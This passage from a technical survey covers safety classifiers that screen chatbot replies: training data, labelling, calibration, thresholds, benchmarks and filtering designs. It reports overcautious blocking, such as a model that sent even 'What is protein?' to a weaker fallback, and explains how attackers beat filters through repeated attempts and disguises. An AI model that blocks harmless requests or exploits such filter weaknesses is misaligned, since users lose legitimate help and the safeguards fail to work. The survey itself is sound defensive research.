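The small benefit from context may also be specific to this test. The test set has 2,598 messages from 191 conversations, nearly 14 per conversation, so it must include the workers' messages as well as the chatbots' replies. Across the whole dataset, people wrote about two thirds of the offensive messages, and many of those are offensive without context. A test on chatbot replies alone might show a larger benefit.

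Most of the benefit of context came from the message just before the one being judged. On validation data, F1 was 76.6 with no context, 80.0 with one earlier message and 80.6 with three. But performance fell when the amount of context at test time didn't match training. A classifier trained without context scored 66.5 when given three earlier messages, and one trained with three scored 67.9 when given none.

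Xu and colleagues released the data and a classifier trained on them. They also trained the classifier on the Wikipedia comments and both of Dinan and colleagues' single-message sets, weighting Wikipedia three times as heavily as each of the others. This mixture kept scores on the older tests nearly unchanged, so the classifier avoided most of the loss that Dinan and colleagues had seen after adversarial training.

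### Writing examples from a constitution

Crowdworkers are slow, and few know enough chemistry to write realistic questions about chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, had a language model write the examples instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues' system, they describe a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that names forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The rules forbid content about acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, but permit explanations of high-school chemistry.

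A model trained to be helpful but not harmless wrote queries for every category, then harmful and harmless replies to each query, because an ordinary chat model would refuse. A second model removed any refusals. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples or rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques, without changing their meaning or label. More training data and more varied rewrites generally made the classifiers harder to fool.

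When Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier with examples written from the constitution's permitted categories, its robustness to attacks was over 40% higher than without them, even though both versions also had a large pool of ordinary harmless text. The harmless examples help to catch attacks because the developer has to limit false alarms. If harmless chemistry questions get high scores, the developer has to raise the threshold to let them through, and more attacks then pass as well.

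The permitted categories include other crimes, such as Ponzi schemes, because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons. Removing the other crimes, the harmless chemistry or the harmless general topics made the classifiers worse. But hard negatives can come too close to the boundary. An automated attacker produced supposedly benign examples, but many resembled the forbidden categories so closely that Sharma and colleagues left them out as noise.

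A classifier can also inherit a definition of harm from the model it starts from. The best results came from starting with a base model. Starting with a chat model that had harmlessness training made the classifier worse, probably because that training had taught the model a broader idea of harm. For instance, a chat model may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, whereas the constitution covered explosives only in connection with chemical weapons.

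A developer can easily change the policy by editing a rule in the constitution and generating new data. But the conversations a model invents may differ from what users write. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the later system, still say that training data closer to real traffic might improve it.

### Guards that learn from other models' labels

Training sets have grown well beyond Llama Guard's 13,997 examples. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark paper, lists 514,617 for NemotronGuard, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard. These totals are not directly comparable. For example, the Qwen Team translated its material into 15 additional languages, so many of its examples are versions of the same conversation.

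Labelling millions of examples by hand is too expensive, so language models now do most of the labelling. The Qwen Team combined labels from several Qwen models by voting, using a small human-labelled set as a reference. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled validation data. If precision and recall were both 0.9, one in ten "unsafe" labels would be wrong, and one in ten unsafe examples would be labelled "safe".

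Labelling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because a guard can average out random errors but can learn the pattern. If every labelling model mistakes a certain kind of sarcasm for friendliness, neither voting nor more data will help. The Qwen Team acknowledges that its labels contained noise and used a larger Qwen model to correct some of them. But the labelling models, the correcting model and the guard all belong to the same family, so they may well make the same errors.

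Labelling extra training data with an existing classifier adds no new judgement about what is unsafe, and it can make the new classifier worse. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had one of their classifiers label a large collection of Reddit and crowdworker conversations, then trained a new classifier on these labels as well as the original ones. Its average F1 on four test sets was 79.9, compared with 81.6 for a classifier of the same size trained without the extra data.

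Some labelling procedures leave no way to correct mistaken labels. For *GLiGuard*, Fastino Labs took safe and unsafe labels from an existing dataset and used GPT-4.1 to categorise the harm in each unsafe example. It gave GPT-4.1 the existing label and required it to pick one of 14 categories, so a harmless reply mislabelled "unsafe" would also get a harm category.

Test data can have the same problem. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a streaming classifier, includes a benchmark of newly generated replies. Kimi-K2, a large language model, labelled both the training and test examples. A high score on such a benchmark shows that the classifier agrees with Kimi-K2, but is weaker evidence that either is right.

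*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a process for dealing with doubtful labels, in which one model writes the labels and reasoning and a verifier checks them. The developers also dropped cases where labels did not match. This makes the data cleaner but probably removes many borderline cases, which are the most important ones for training a guard. Another step splits the reasoning about each exchange into one version for the prompt and one for the reply, which should help reduce prompt leakage.

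*DT-Guard* (2026) keeps uncertain cases in its training data. Its developers reduced 1.92 million examples to about 812,000, of which 361,460 concern replies. When the three votes on an example were not unanimous, they gave it a third label, "borderline". The guard can then learn which cases are doubtful, though unanimous votes can still be wrong.

### When people disagree about the right answer

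Human labels are not a fixed standard either. Sun and colleagues measured agreement between their workers with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if people gave their answers at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. DiaSafety's overall kappa was 0.37, with 0.50 for replies that offend the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for replies that ignore a risk.

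If safe and unsafe answers were equally common, pₑ would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.37 would mean that two workers agreed on about 69% of replies. Suppose that each worker independently gave the right answer 80% of the time. Two workers would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of replies, close to this figure. A majority of three would be right with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2\approx 0.90$$

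Under these assumptions, one label in ten is wrong, so a perfect classifier would appear only 90% accurate. The estimate is rough because real workers share assumptions and make similar mistakes. It also assumes that every reply has a correct label. When people disagree because their standards differ, more votes give a more precise estimate of the majority's opinion but don't establish which label is correct.

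Sun and colleagues labelled two categories automatically, so these have no kappa. People agreed with those labels on 92% and 93% of a sample of 200. Their classifier had an F1 of 94.5 on both categories, well above its scores on the categories that people labelled. It may have scored higher partly by reproducing the labelling program's output, including its errors.

Agreement was only somewhat better for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Xu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.53 when annotators chose between offensive and safe. It fell to 0.41 when they had to name the types of offence.

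Whole datasets disagree in a similar way. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports what happened when its authors trained the same guard design on three different datasets. The scores are F1 on unsafe user prompts:

| Training dataset | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
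| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test that matched its training data. Different kinds of prompts could explain part of the gap, but the Qwen Team's results suggest that the datasets also apply different standards. Its 4-billion-parameter guard can treat "controversial" prompts as either unsafe or safe. Treating them as safe raised F1 on ToxicChat from 69.5 to 82.8 and lowered it on Aegis from 90.8 to 76.3. The guard and its three-way verdicts were the same in both cases, so the datasets must differ in what they count as unsafe. On English replies, the choice never changed the score by more than about five points. The Qwen Team used the better setting for each benchmark when it calculated its averages, so they somewhat overstate the performance a developer would get, who usually has to pick one setting for all users.

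### Whose judgement the labels record

Labels can also be biased against particular groups. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and colleagues that widely used hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of harm. Chatbots mostly write standard English, but the context given to a reply-level classifier still includes the user's dialect. A classifier with prompt leakage could therefore flag harmless replies more often when they are addressed to users who write in that dialect.

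A classifier's dialect bias is difficult to measure because the generator may be biased too. A study cited by Xu and colleagues found that chatbots gave more offensive replies when the user's message was in African American English. A higher rate of flagged replies for these users could reflect worse replies, an unfair classifier or both. To separate the causes, a developer would need to hold the reply fixed and change only the dialect of the context.

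Researchers have tried to reduce bias in both the labels and the training. Sap and colleagues proposed priming annotators by drawing their attention to the writer's likely dialect or race before they judge a message. Others have balanced datasets across groups or added copies of examples with the genders swapped. These methods address known groups and features, so someone has to notice the bias first.

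Majority voting can hide this kind of bias. If a remark offends mainly members of a small minority, three randomly chosen annotators will often include none of them, and a lone objector will be outvoted. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their test set, which relied on agreement among English-speaking annotators in the United States.

A developer can keep the disagreement by training on the share q of annotators who called a reply unsafe. The loss for a score s is then

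$$L=-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$$

This loss is lowest when s equals q. If two of three annotators object, the classifier learns to give a score of about 0.67, whereas a majority label would push the score towards 1. Three annotators give only a coarse estimate of a population's views, and an average doesn't show who objected. Keeping each annotator's answer and some information about their background would let a developer check whether one group objects much more often than the rest.

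Xu and colleagues asked workers to guess what share of the population would find a reply unsafe, with options from nearly 0% to over 50%. Their classifier had only two classes, so it could not distinguish between these levels.

The Qwen Team's "controversial" label preserves a middle category, but it is based on disagreement between models. The team split its data into two halves and trained a strict and a permissive model on each half by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then classified the half it was not trained on, and the team labeled any example on which the pair differed "controversial". This method finds examples near the models' own boundary between safe and unsafe, but it would miss a reply that sharply divides people if both models classified it as safe with high confidence.

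## How a score becomes a decision

A score has no effect on a conversation until the developer chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more unsafe replies but also more safe ones. Unless the classifier scores every unsafe reply above every safe one, the developer has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard that reads text and images and rechecks a streamed answer after every sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

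### The cheapest threshold

Suppose that missing an unsafe reply costs C_miss, that blocking a safe one costs C_block, and that the score s is the true probability that the reply is unsafe. Passing the reply has an expected cost of s × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$s>\frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

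If missing a harmful reply is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. A developer can set a separate threshold for each category of harm, since missing a weapons recipe is worse than missing an insult.

*YuFeng-XGuard* uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies. Under the cost rule, 0.8 would mean that blocking a safe reply is four times as bad as missing an unsafe one. Few developers would weigh the errors that way, so a more likely explanation is that the guard's scores for replies are too high and the threshold compensates.

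A developer needs a graded score to move the threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where developers can adjust the threshold on the probability that the guard's first token is "unsafe". It claims that Qwen3Guard can't support this because it writes its labels as text and its first token doesn't give the verdict. This is true of the first token, but anyone who has the model's weights can read the probabilities at the later position where the verdict word appears. Lek and colleagues report an AUPRC for Qwen3Guard, which they could not have calculated without graded scores.

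### Whether the score is a probability

The cost rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that its scores match observed frequencies. Of all the replies that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, 80% are unsafe. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N verdicts into M bins by confidence, which is the probability the classifier gave to its own verdict, so a score of 0.1 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.9. It then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin B:

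$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

As an invented example, suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 85% are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and 65% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5%, or 8%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guards on four sets of replies. Average ECE ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The guards that Lek and colleagues tested in 2026 look better calibrated, with an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard, 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 8.8% for their own guard. But four of the seven datasets in these averages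 contain only prompts, and ECE varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard 3, for example, had an ECE of 2.5% on replies from XSTest and 26.6% on BeaverTails.

ECE can also fail to reveal very confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4's average ECE was an unremarkable 12.7%, but its average cross-entropy loss was 1.69, compared with 0.69 for a program that gives every message a score of 0.5.

### What temperature scaling changes

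Temperature scaling tries to correct overconfidence by dividing the logits by a constant T, which the developer fits on labelled examples:

$$s_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}}{T}\right)$$

With a gap of 4 between the logits, the score is 0.98 when T is 1 and 0.88 when T is 2. Changing T moves no score across 0.5 and keeps the replies in the same order, so F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and AUPRC do not change. A developer who picks a threshold by counting errors on labelled replies gains nothing from scaling, because the best threshold moves with the scores. Scaling helps only when the developer treats the score as a probability, as in the cost rule.

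Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest prompts and applied it to the four sets of replies. Average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. Na had more success with the image-reading guard, reducing its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature.

A single temperature can't correct a guard that errs mostly in one direction. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC of 90.9 on replies from SafeRLHF but an F1 of only 26.2 at a threshold of 0.5. It ranked the replies well but gave most of the unsafe ones scores below 0.5. Dividing its logits by a constant would leave those scores below 0.5. Lowering the threshold or adding a constant to the logit gap would catch many of the unsafe replies.

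### Scores with no middle

Reasoning guards tend to give extreme scores, sometimes almost exclusively. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that reasons about text and images, were practically 0 or 1. When the threshold was set to keep false positives to 1%, the guard retained only about a tenth of its recall. Too many safe replies had the same top score as the unsafe ones, and no threshold can separate replies with equal scores.

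Averaging the verdicts of several runs may not help much. Na resampled the reasoning five times and found that only 2.5% of verdicts on text changed, so for most replies the average would still be 0 or 1.

With a well-graded score, a service can also send doubtful replies to a person or a stronger model instead of passing or blocking them. When Na's own guard set aside the less confident half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Few services could have people review half of their replies, so the share that a guard decides by itself matters as much as its accuracy on that share. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a test of both, using a confidence threshold tuned on development data and then applied to unfamiliar policies and agent tasks. A version of the guard without the paper's calibration training had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases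 than the version with that training.

### When almost every reply is safe

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the unsafe replies and flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 8% of its flags are right. If the false positive rate were 0.05%, it would flag 50 safe replies, and 64% of its flags would be right. In general, with π as the share of replies that are unsafe, R as recall and F as the false positive rate,

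$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

Raising the threshold lowers F, but it usually lowers R too. Suppose lowering F to 0.05% also lowers recall from 90% to 70%. The developer would miss 20 more unsafe replies and block 949 fewer safe ones. The lower threshold is then better only if a miss is more than about 47 times as bad as a wrongly blocked reply.

The rarity of unsafe replies also undoes calibration. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the replies are unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a reply in that set is unsafe. In the chatbot's traffic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 999, compared with 1 to 1 in the test set. If each kind of reply, safe or unsafe, looks the same in traffic as in the test set, the correct odds for a reply scored at 0.9 are 9 × 1/999, which is a probability of 0.9%. A reply would need a score of 0.999 to be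 as likely unsafe as safe. The cost rule therefore needs scores corrected for real traffic, and the important distinctions are between scores very close to 1, where overconfident guards give many replies nearly the same score.

Many developers could instead set the threshold by limiting the false positive rate, which works even with uncalibrated scores. They would score a large sample of ordinary replies, have people review the highest-scoring ones and remove any that are unsafe, and then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of the remaining replies scores above it. The sample has to be large because, at a rate of 0.05%, a developer would expect only five false positives in 10,000 safe replies.

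### What the benchmarks measure

Five public sets of labelled replies appear often in comparisons of guards. The sizes and unsafe shares below come from Lenin and colleagues. The last column gives the F1 score of a program that flags every reply, calculated from the unsafe share.

| Benchmark | What it labels | Replies | Unsafe | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardTest | Harm in replies to adversarial and ordinary prompts | 1,689 | 16.7% | 28.6 |
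| BeaverTails | Safety of answers in question-and-answer pairs | 3,021 | 57.4% | 72.9 |
| XSTest replies | Harm in replies to prompts from a set built around harmless questions that sound dangerous | 446 | 17.5% | 29.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Safety of replies under NVIDIA's content policy | 813 | 48.5% | 65.3 |
| HarmBench | Harm in replies to requests for harmful behaviour | 400 | 50.0% | 66.7 |

The next table gives F1 scores on finished replies for several guards and two general chat models. Yu and colleagues ran the first three benchmarks themselves in 2026. The Aegis 2.0 and HarmBench scores come from the Qwen Team's 2025 report, as cited by Lenin and colleagues, so they are less independent.

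| Model | WildGuardTest | BeaverTails | XSTest replies | Aegis 2.0 | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 77.2 | 84.3 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 75.3 | 83.8 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 66.1 | 84.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 63.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 81.8 | 88.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4 | 70.2 | 89.3 | – | – |

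On BeaverTails, both Llama Guards and Gemini scored below a program that flags everything. Llama Guard 3 scored 67.7 on BeaverTails and 70.7 on WildGuardTest, but the WildGuardTest result is much better because flagging everything there scores only 28.6.

The scores are fairly reproducible. Lek and colleagues ran the same four guards as Yu and colleagues on BeaverTails and XSTest replies, and seven of the eight results agree to within about 0.3 points. The exception is Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails, at 86.6 against 84.3. Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" replies as unsafe, and this could explain the gap if Yu and colleagues treated that label differently.

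The rankings are less reliable, because both teams were presenting their own guards. Yu and colleagues' guard has the best average F1 in their comparison, at 88.7, against 88.5 for Qwen3Guard and 88.3 for WildGuard, but that average includes a benchmark they built. On the four outside benchmarks, including SafeRLHF, their guard averages 86.2, behind Qwen3Guard (86.8) and WildGuard (86.5). Differences this small mean little. XSTest, for example, has only about 78 unsafe replies, so each one changes recall by about 1.3 points.

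The choice of test examples can affect a score more than the choice of guard. On SafeRLHF, Lek and colleagues' score for Llama Guard 3 was nearly twice the Qwen Team's. Yu and colleagues found an F1 of 88.7, close to the higher score. Lek and colleagues had kept only prompts with one safe and one unsafe reply, which probably left out many doubtful cases.

### Why F1 does not carry over to deployment

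A guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 86 on a benchmark where half the replies are unsafe. Its F1 is 78 on a benchmark with WildGuardTest's share of unsafe replies, and 3 in traffic where one reply in 1,000 is unsafe. F1 falls because unsafe replies are rarer, even though the guard's ability to tell safe replies from unsafe ones is the same in all three cases.

Benchmarks can also make a guard look worse than it would be in use. Lenin and colleagues' HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 14.3% of the safe replies across six benchmarks, a rate that would make it useless as a filter. But many of those replies discuss weapons, drugs or crime, and most people ask a chatbot about other things. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, but developers have to measure it on that traffic. Even if their content were typical, the benchmarks would be too small to measure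 a low rate. XSTest has 368 safe replies, so a guard with a false positive rate of 0.05% would flag 0.2 of them on average.

### Changes of policy, language, length and generator

A guard's accuracy usually falls when its input differs from the data its developers used. The best evidence on changes of policy is indirect and concerns prompts. In the previous section's comparison of training datasets, guards trained on a different dataset scored about 6 to 15 points below the guard whose training data matched the test. Part of that loss comes from a poorly placed threshold. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raises average F1 on replies by about three points. They used one rule for all benchmarks because the dataset a message resembles isn't known in deployment.

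For languages the evidence is more direct. PolyGuardPrompts contains 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, so the content stays the same while the language changes. Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on its replies:

| Language | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
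| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

The guard produces more false positives and more false negatives in Hindi than in English, so changing the threshold could not bring its performance up to the English level. The true drop may be larger or smaller than the table shows. Lenin and colleagues designed corrective training data from the guard's failures on this benchmark, which inflates the scores, and poor translations could make a language look harder than it is.

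Evidence on conversation length is thin. Xu and colleagues' 2020 classifier lost about 10 points of F1 when given context it had not trained with. Lek and colleagues added harmless filler to prompts and varied the position of the harmful phrase. Several decoder guards became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long prompt, while Lek and colleagues' own guard stayed close to its best score. They attribute the difference to decoders' one-directional attention. Nobody in these comparisons ran the same test on long replies. HaloGuard 2.0 trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and it scores longer replies using one window at the start and another at the end, so the middle of a very long reply would go unchecked.

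A guard's F1 also depends on which model wrote the replies. Liu and colleagues grouped replies to jailbreak attempts by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0 on replies by Llama 2 to 91.2 on replies by Starling, another open chat model. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, which suggests a common cause. If Llama 2 refused more often than the other models, a smaller share of its replies would have been unsafe, and F1 would have been lower even for a guard that worked equally well on every model's replies.

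Expected calibration error (ECE) gives better evidence of a real change across generators. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% across the ten generators. The original Llama Guard had its lowest ECE, 10.5%, on Llama 2, and 23.0% or more on every other model. Its developers trained it on replies from Llama models, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that training on one model's replies makes a guard less reliable on others. The generators are old, but a developer who switches to a new one should still expect to recheck the threshold.

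A guard that works well on a reasoning model's finished text may be unusable on partial text from the same model, because reasoning about a harmful request can sound alarming until the model declines. Yu and colleagues built a test set, StreamSafe, whose replies include the generator's reasoning. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 95.3 on the complete texts, but when it checked the text after each sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe replies at some point, compared with 7.9% on WildGuardTest.

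### Errors and disagreements

A benchmark counts a guard's verdict as wrong whenever it differs from the label, but the guard and the label sometimes follow different policies. HaloGuard 2.0's policy treats a rude reply as safe if it gives no help with anything harmful. On a dataset that labels insults as unsafe, the guard would be marked wrong every time it correctly applied this rule to an insult. Lenin and colleagues excluded one such dataset, RTP-LX, for this reason.

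Harm categories vary so much between guards that *AprielGuard* describes category-level comparisons as unreliable and compares only safe and unsafe verdicts. This makes it possible to score the guards even though their policies still differ.

To separate the two cases, a developer can relabel the disputed replies under the policy that the guard is supposed to enforce. If the guard still disagrees with the label, it made a true error. Lenin and colleagues did this for 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0. They judged 66.6% to be true errors, 19.4% to be wrong labels and 18.1% to be policy disagreements, with some counted under two causes. About a third of the apparent errors were therefore not true errors. If the 3,107 errors were all that the guard made on the 12,347 benchmark replies, a guard that followed the policy perfectly would still disagree with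 at least 8% of the labels.

The developers judged their own guard against their own policy, so they may have been too quick to blame the labels. They also examined only the replies where the guard and the label disagreed. When both are wrong in the same way, the benchmark counts the guard's answer as correct, and a developer can find those errors only by also relabelling a sample of the replies where the two agree.

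## Filtering replies before the user sees them

A filtered system is a generator plus a classifier that can block or replace the generator's replies. When a reply scores above the threshold, the system still has to send the user something. What it sends instead affects how many unsafe replies get through and how much a false alarm harms the conversation.

### What the system can do on a flag

The simplest way to handle a flagged message is to send a canned reply. In 2020, Xu and colleagues built chatbots that could apologise for not knowing what to say, or change the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as paddleboarding. Their filter checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if it flagged either one, the chatbot sent a canned reply instead. The canned reply then became part of the conversation history, so the chatbot could continue from it.

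People seem to mind a change of subject less than an apology. Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots to write these substitutes themselves, then asked people whether they would prefer a long conversation with one of them or with the original chatbot. People chose the apologising version in 40% of comparisons, significantly less often than the original. They chose the version that changed the subject in 46%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But changing to a random topic can itself be unsafe. If a user mentions suicide and the chatbot changes the subject, the reply counts as ignoring a risk under Sun and colleagues' taxonomy. A filter therefore needs different substitutes for different categories of harm.

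The system can also ask the generator for another reply, or generate n candidates and send the one with the lowest score. Both methods give the user a real answer after a false alarm. Choosing the safest of n candidates requires generating n replies for every message, and the user sees nothing until the classifier has scored them all. This method also needs a threshold, because even the lowest-scoring candidate can be unsafe.

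If part of a reply is already on the user's screen, the system can stop the reply or let another model finish it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how this works for a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer gets a refusal or, with the right setting, an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. When the block comes mid-reply, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already written. This limits what comes next, but the user may already have read something harmful. Sending the same request to Fable 5 again produces another refusal because the flagged content is still in the conversation history.

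Handing over to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer. Under the previous section's rule for setting the threshold, this justifies a lower one. Anthropic went far in this direction, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules, and biology-related switches fell by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests but gives no recall figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from better classification and how much from a more permissive boundary.

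A system could also weaken its reply without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this for requests about developing frontier language models, and critics objected that researchers would no longer be able to trust their measurements of the model. Simon Willison noted on his blog that the company soon dropped the secrecy and made these requests fall back visibly. However, visible flags let an attacker see which attempts failed. Users of Claude Opus 5 can turn off automatic model switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation and they can edit the message and retry. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including biology requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks.

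### How many unsafe replies survive

Let p be the share of replies that are unsafe before filtering, R the classifier's recall and F its false positive rate. The classifier misses a fraction 1 − R of the unsafe replies, so unsafe replies that pass make up p(1 − R) of the total. Safe replies that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − F). The unsafe share among the replies that pass is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R)+(1-p)(1-F)}$$

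Suppose p is 5%, R is 90% and F is 2%. Of 1,000 replies, 50 are unsafe, and the filter blocks 45 of them, along with 19 of the 950 safe replies. Of the 936 replies that pass, 5 are unsafe, or about 0.5%. Raising recall to 95% would halve that share, while lowering the false positive rate to 1% would barely change it.

The formula gives the right average for a system that sends a canned reply when the classifier flags a draft, but it can be badly wrong for one that resamples. Suppose the generator always writes unsafe replies in one conversation out of 20 and never does in the others. The overall share of unsafe drafts is still 5%, and with canned replies, 0.5% of users get an unsafe reply. If the system instead resamples until a draft passes, and the classifier's errors on different drafts are independent, all of the bad conversations end with an unsafe reply after ten drafts on average,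 so the filter only adds delay. A limit of three drafts, followed by a canned reply, would let an unsafe reply through in 27% of the bad conversations, or 1.4% of all conversations.

Attackers create a similar problem deliberately. They can keep trying, and if the classifier has a 10% chance of missing each harmful reply, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Real errors are also correlated, because a disguise that gets one harmful reply past the classifier will probably work for the next one. The 90% recall measured on a test set then no longer applies. If recall fell to 20% on the disguised replies, and half the replies in the attacker's conversations were unsafe, 45% of the replies that passed the filter would be unsafe.

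How much a second filter helps also depends on how correlated its errors are with those of the first. One filter multiplies the odds that a reply is unsafe by (1 − R)/(1 − F), so in the first example, a second filter with the same error rates and independent errors would lower the unsafe share from 0.53% to about 0.05%. If it missed exactly the same replies as the first, it would not lower the share at all.

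### Filtered chatbots in 2020

Xu and colleagues tested filtering on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. The systems generated replies with a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. When a filter raised a flag, the system changed the subject. The table also shows how often the filtered systems changed the subject in ordinary, friendly chats, and how often people preferred the filtered chatbot to the unfiltered one.

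| Filter | Acceptable replies, adversarial test | Subject changes, ordinary chat | Preferred to no filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 2020 classifier trained on single messages | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| 2020 classifier also trained on provoked chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
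| Provoked-chatbot and topic classifiers together | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

The number of unacceptable replies fell from 81 without a filter to 10 with the best single classifier. The worst replies, which the judges thought most people would find unsafe, fell from 22 to 1. This classifier also interrupted ordinary chats least often, so it did not achieve these reductions by flagging everything.

None of the three safety classifiers made a significant difference to which chatbot people preferred. With the best one, the filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of ordinary replies, so the judges would hardly ever have seen it act. The result is good evidence that the filter left normal conversation alone, but little evidence of how people feel when a filter interrupts them. The topic classifier, which flagged subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, interrupted more often and made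 the chatbot significantly less popular.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether two filters fail independently. Without a filter, 45.0% of replies were unacceptable. The best safety classifier reduced that to 5.6%, and the topic classifier reduced it to 26.7%. If their failures were independent, the two together would leave 45.0% × 0.124 × 0.593, or 3.3%. They left 3.4%. The same calculation for the single-message classifier gives 7.6%, against an observed 7.8%. The errors probably overlap so little because the safety and topic classifiers detect different things. On a set of conversations about sensitive topics, for example, a safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the messages.

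The gain from 55.0% to 94.4% probably overstates what reply filtering alone can do. The filter also reacted to the user's messages, many of which were offensive in these conversations, so it could avoid a bad reply without detecting one. The best classifier was trained on conversations from the same collection effort as the test. Every system was also tested on the same fixed conversations, so nobody could adapt an attack to the filter.

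### Steering the generator at every token

A filter acts after the generator has written something. Classifier-guided decoding uses the score earlier, to change the probability of each next token. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token v, given that the finished reply will be safe, is

$$P(v\mid c,r_{1:t},\text{safe})\;\propto\;P(v\mid c,r_{1:t})\;P(\text{safe}\mid c,r_{1:t},v)$$

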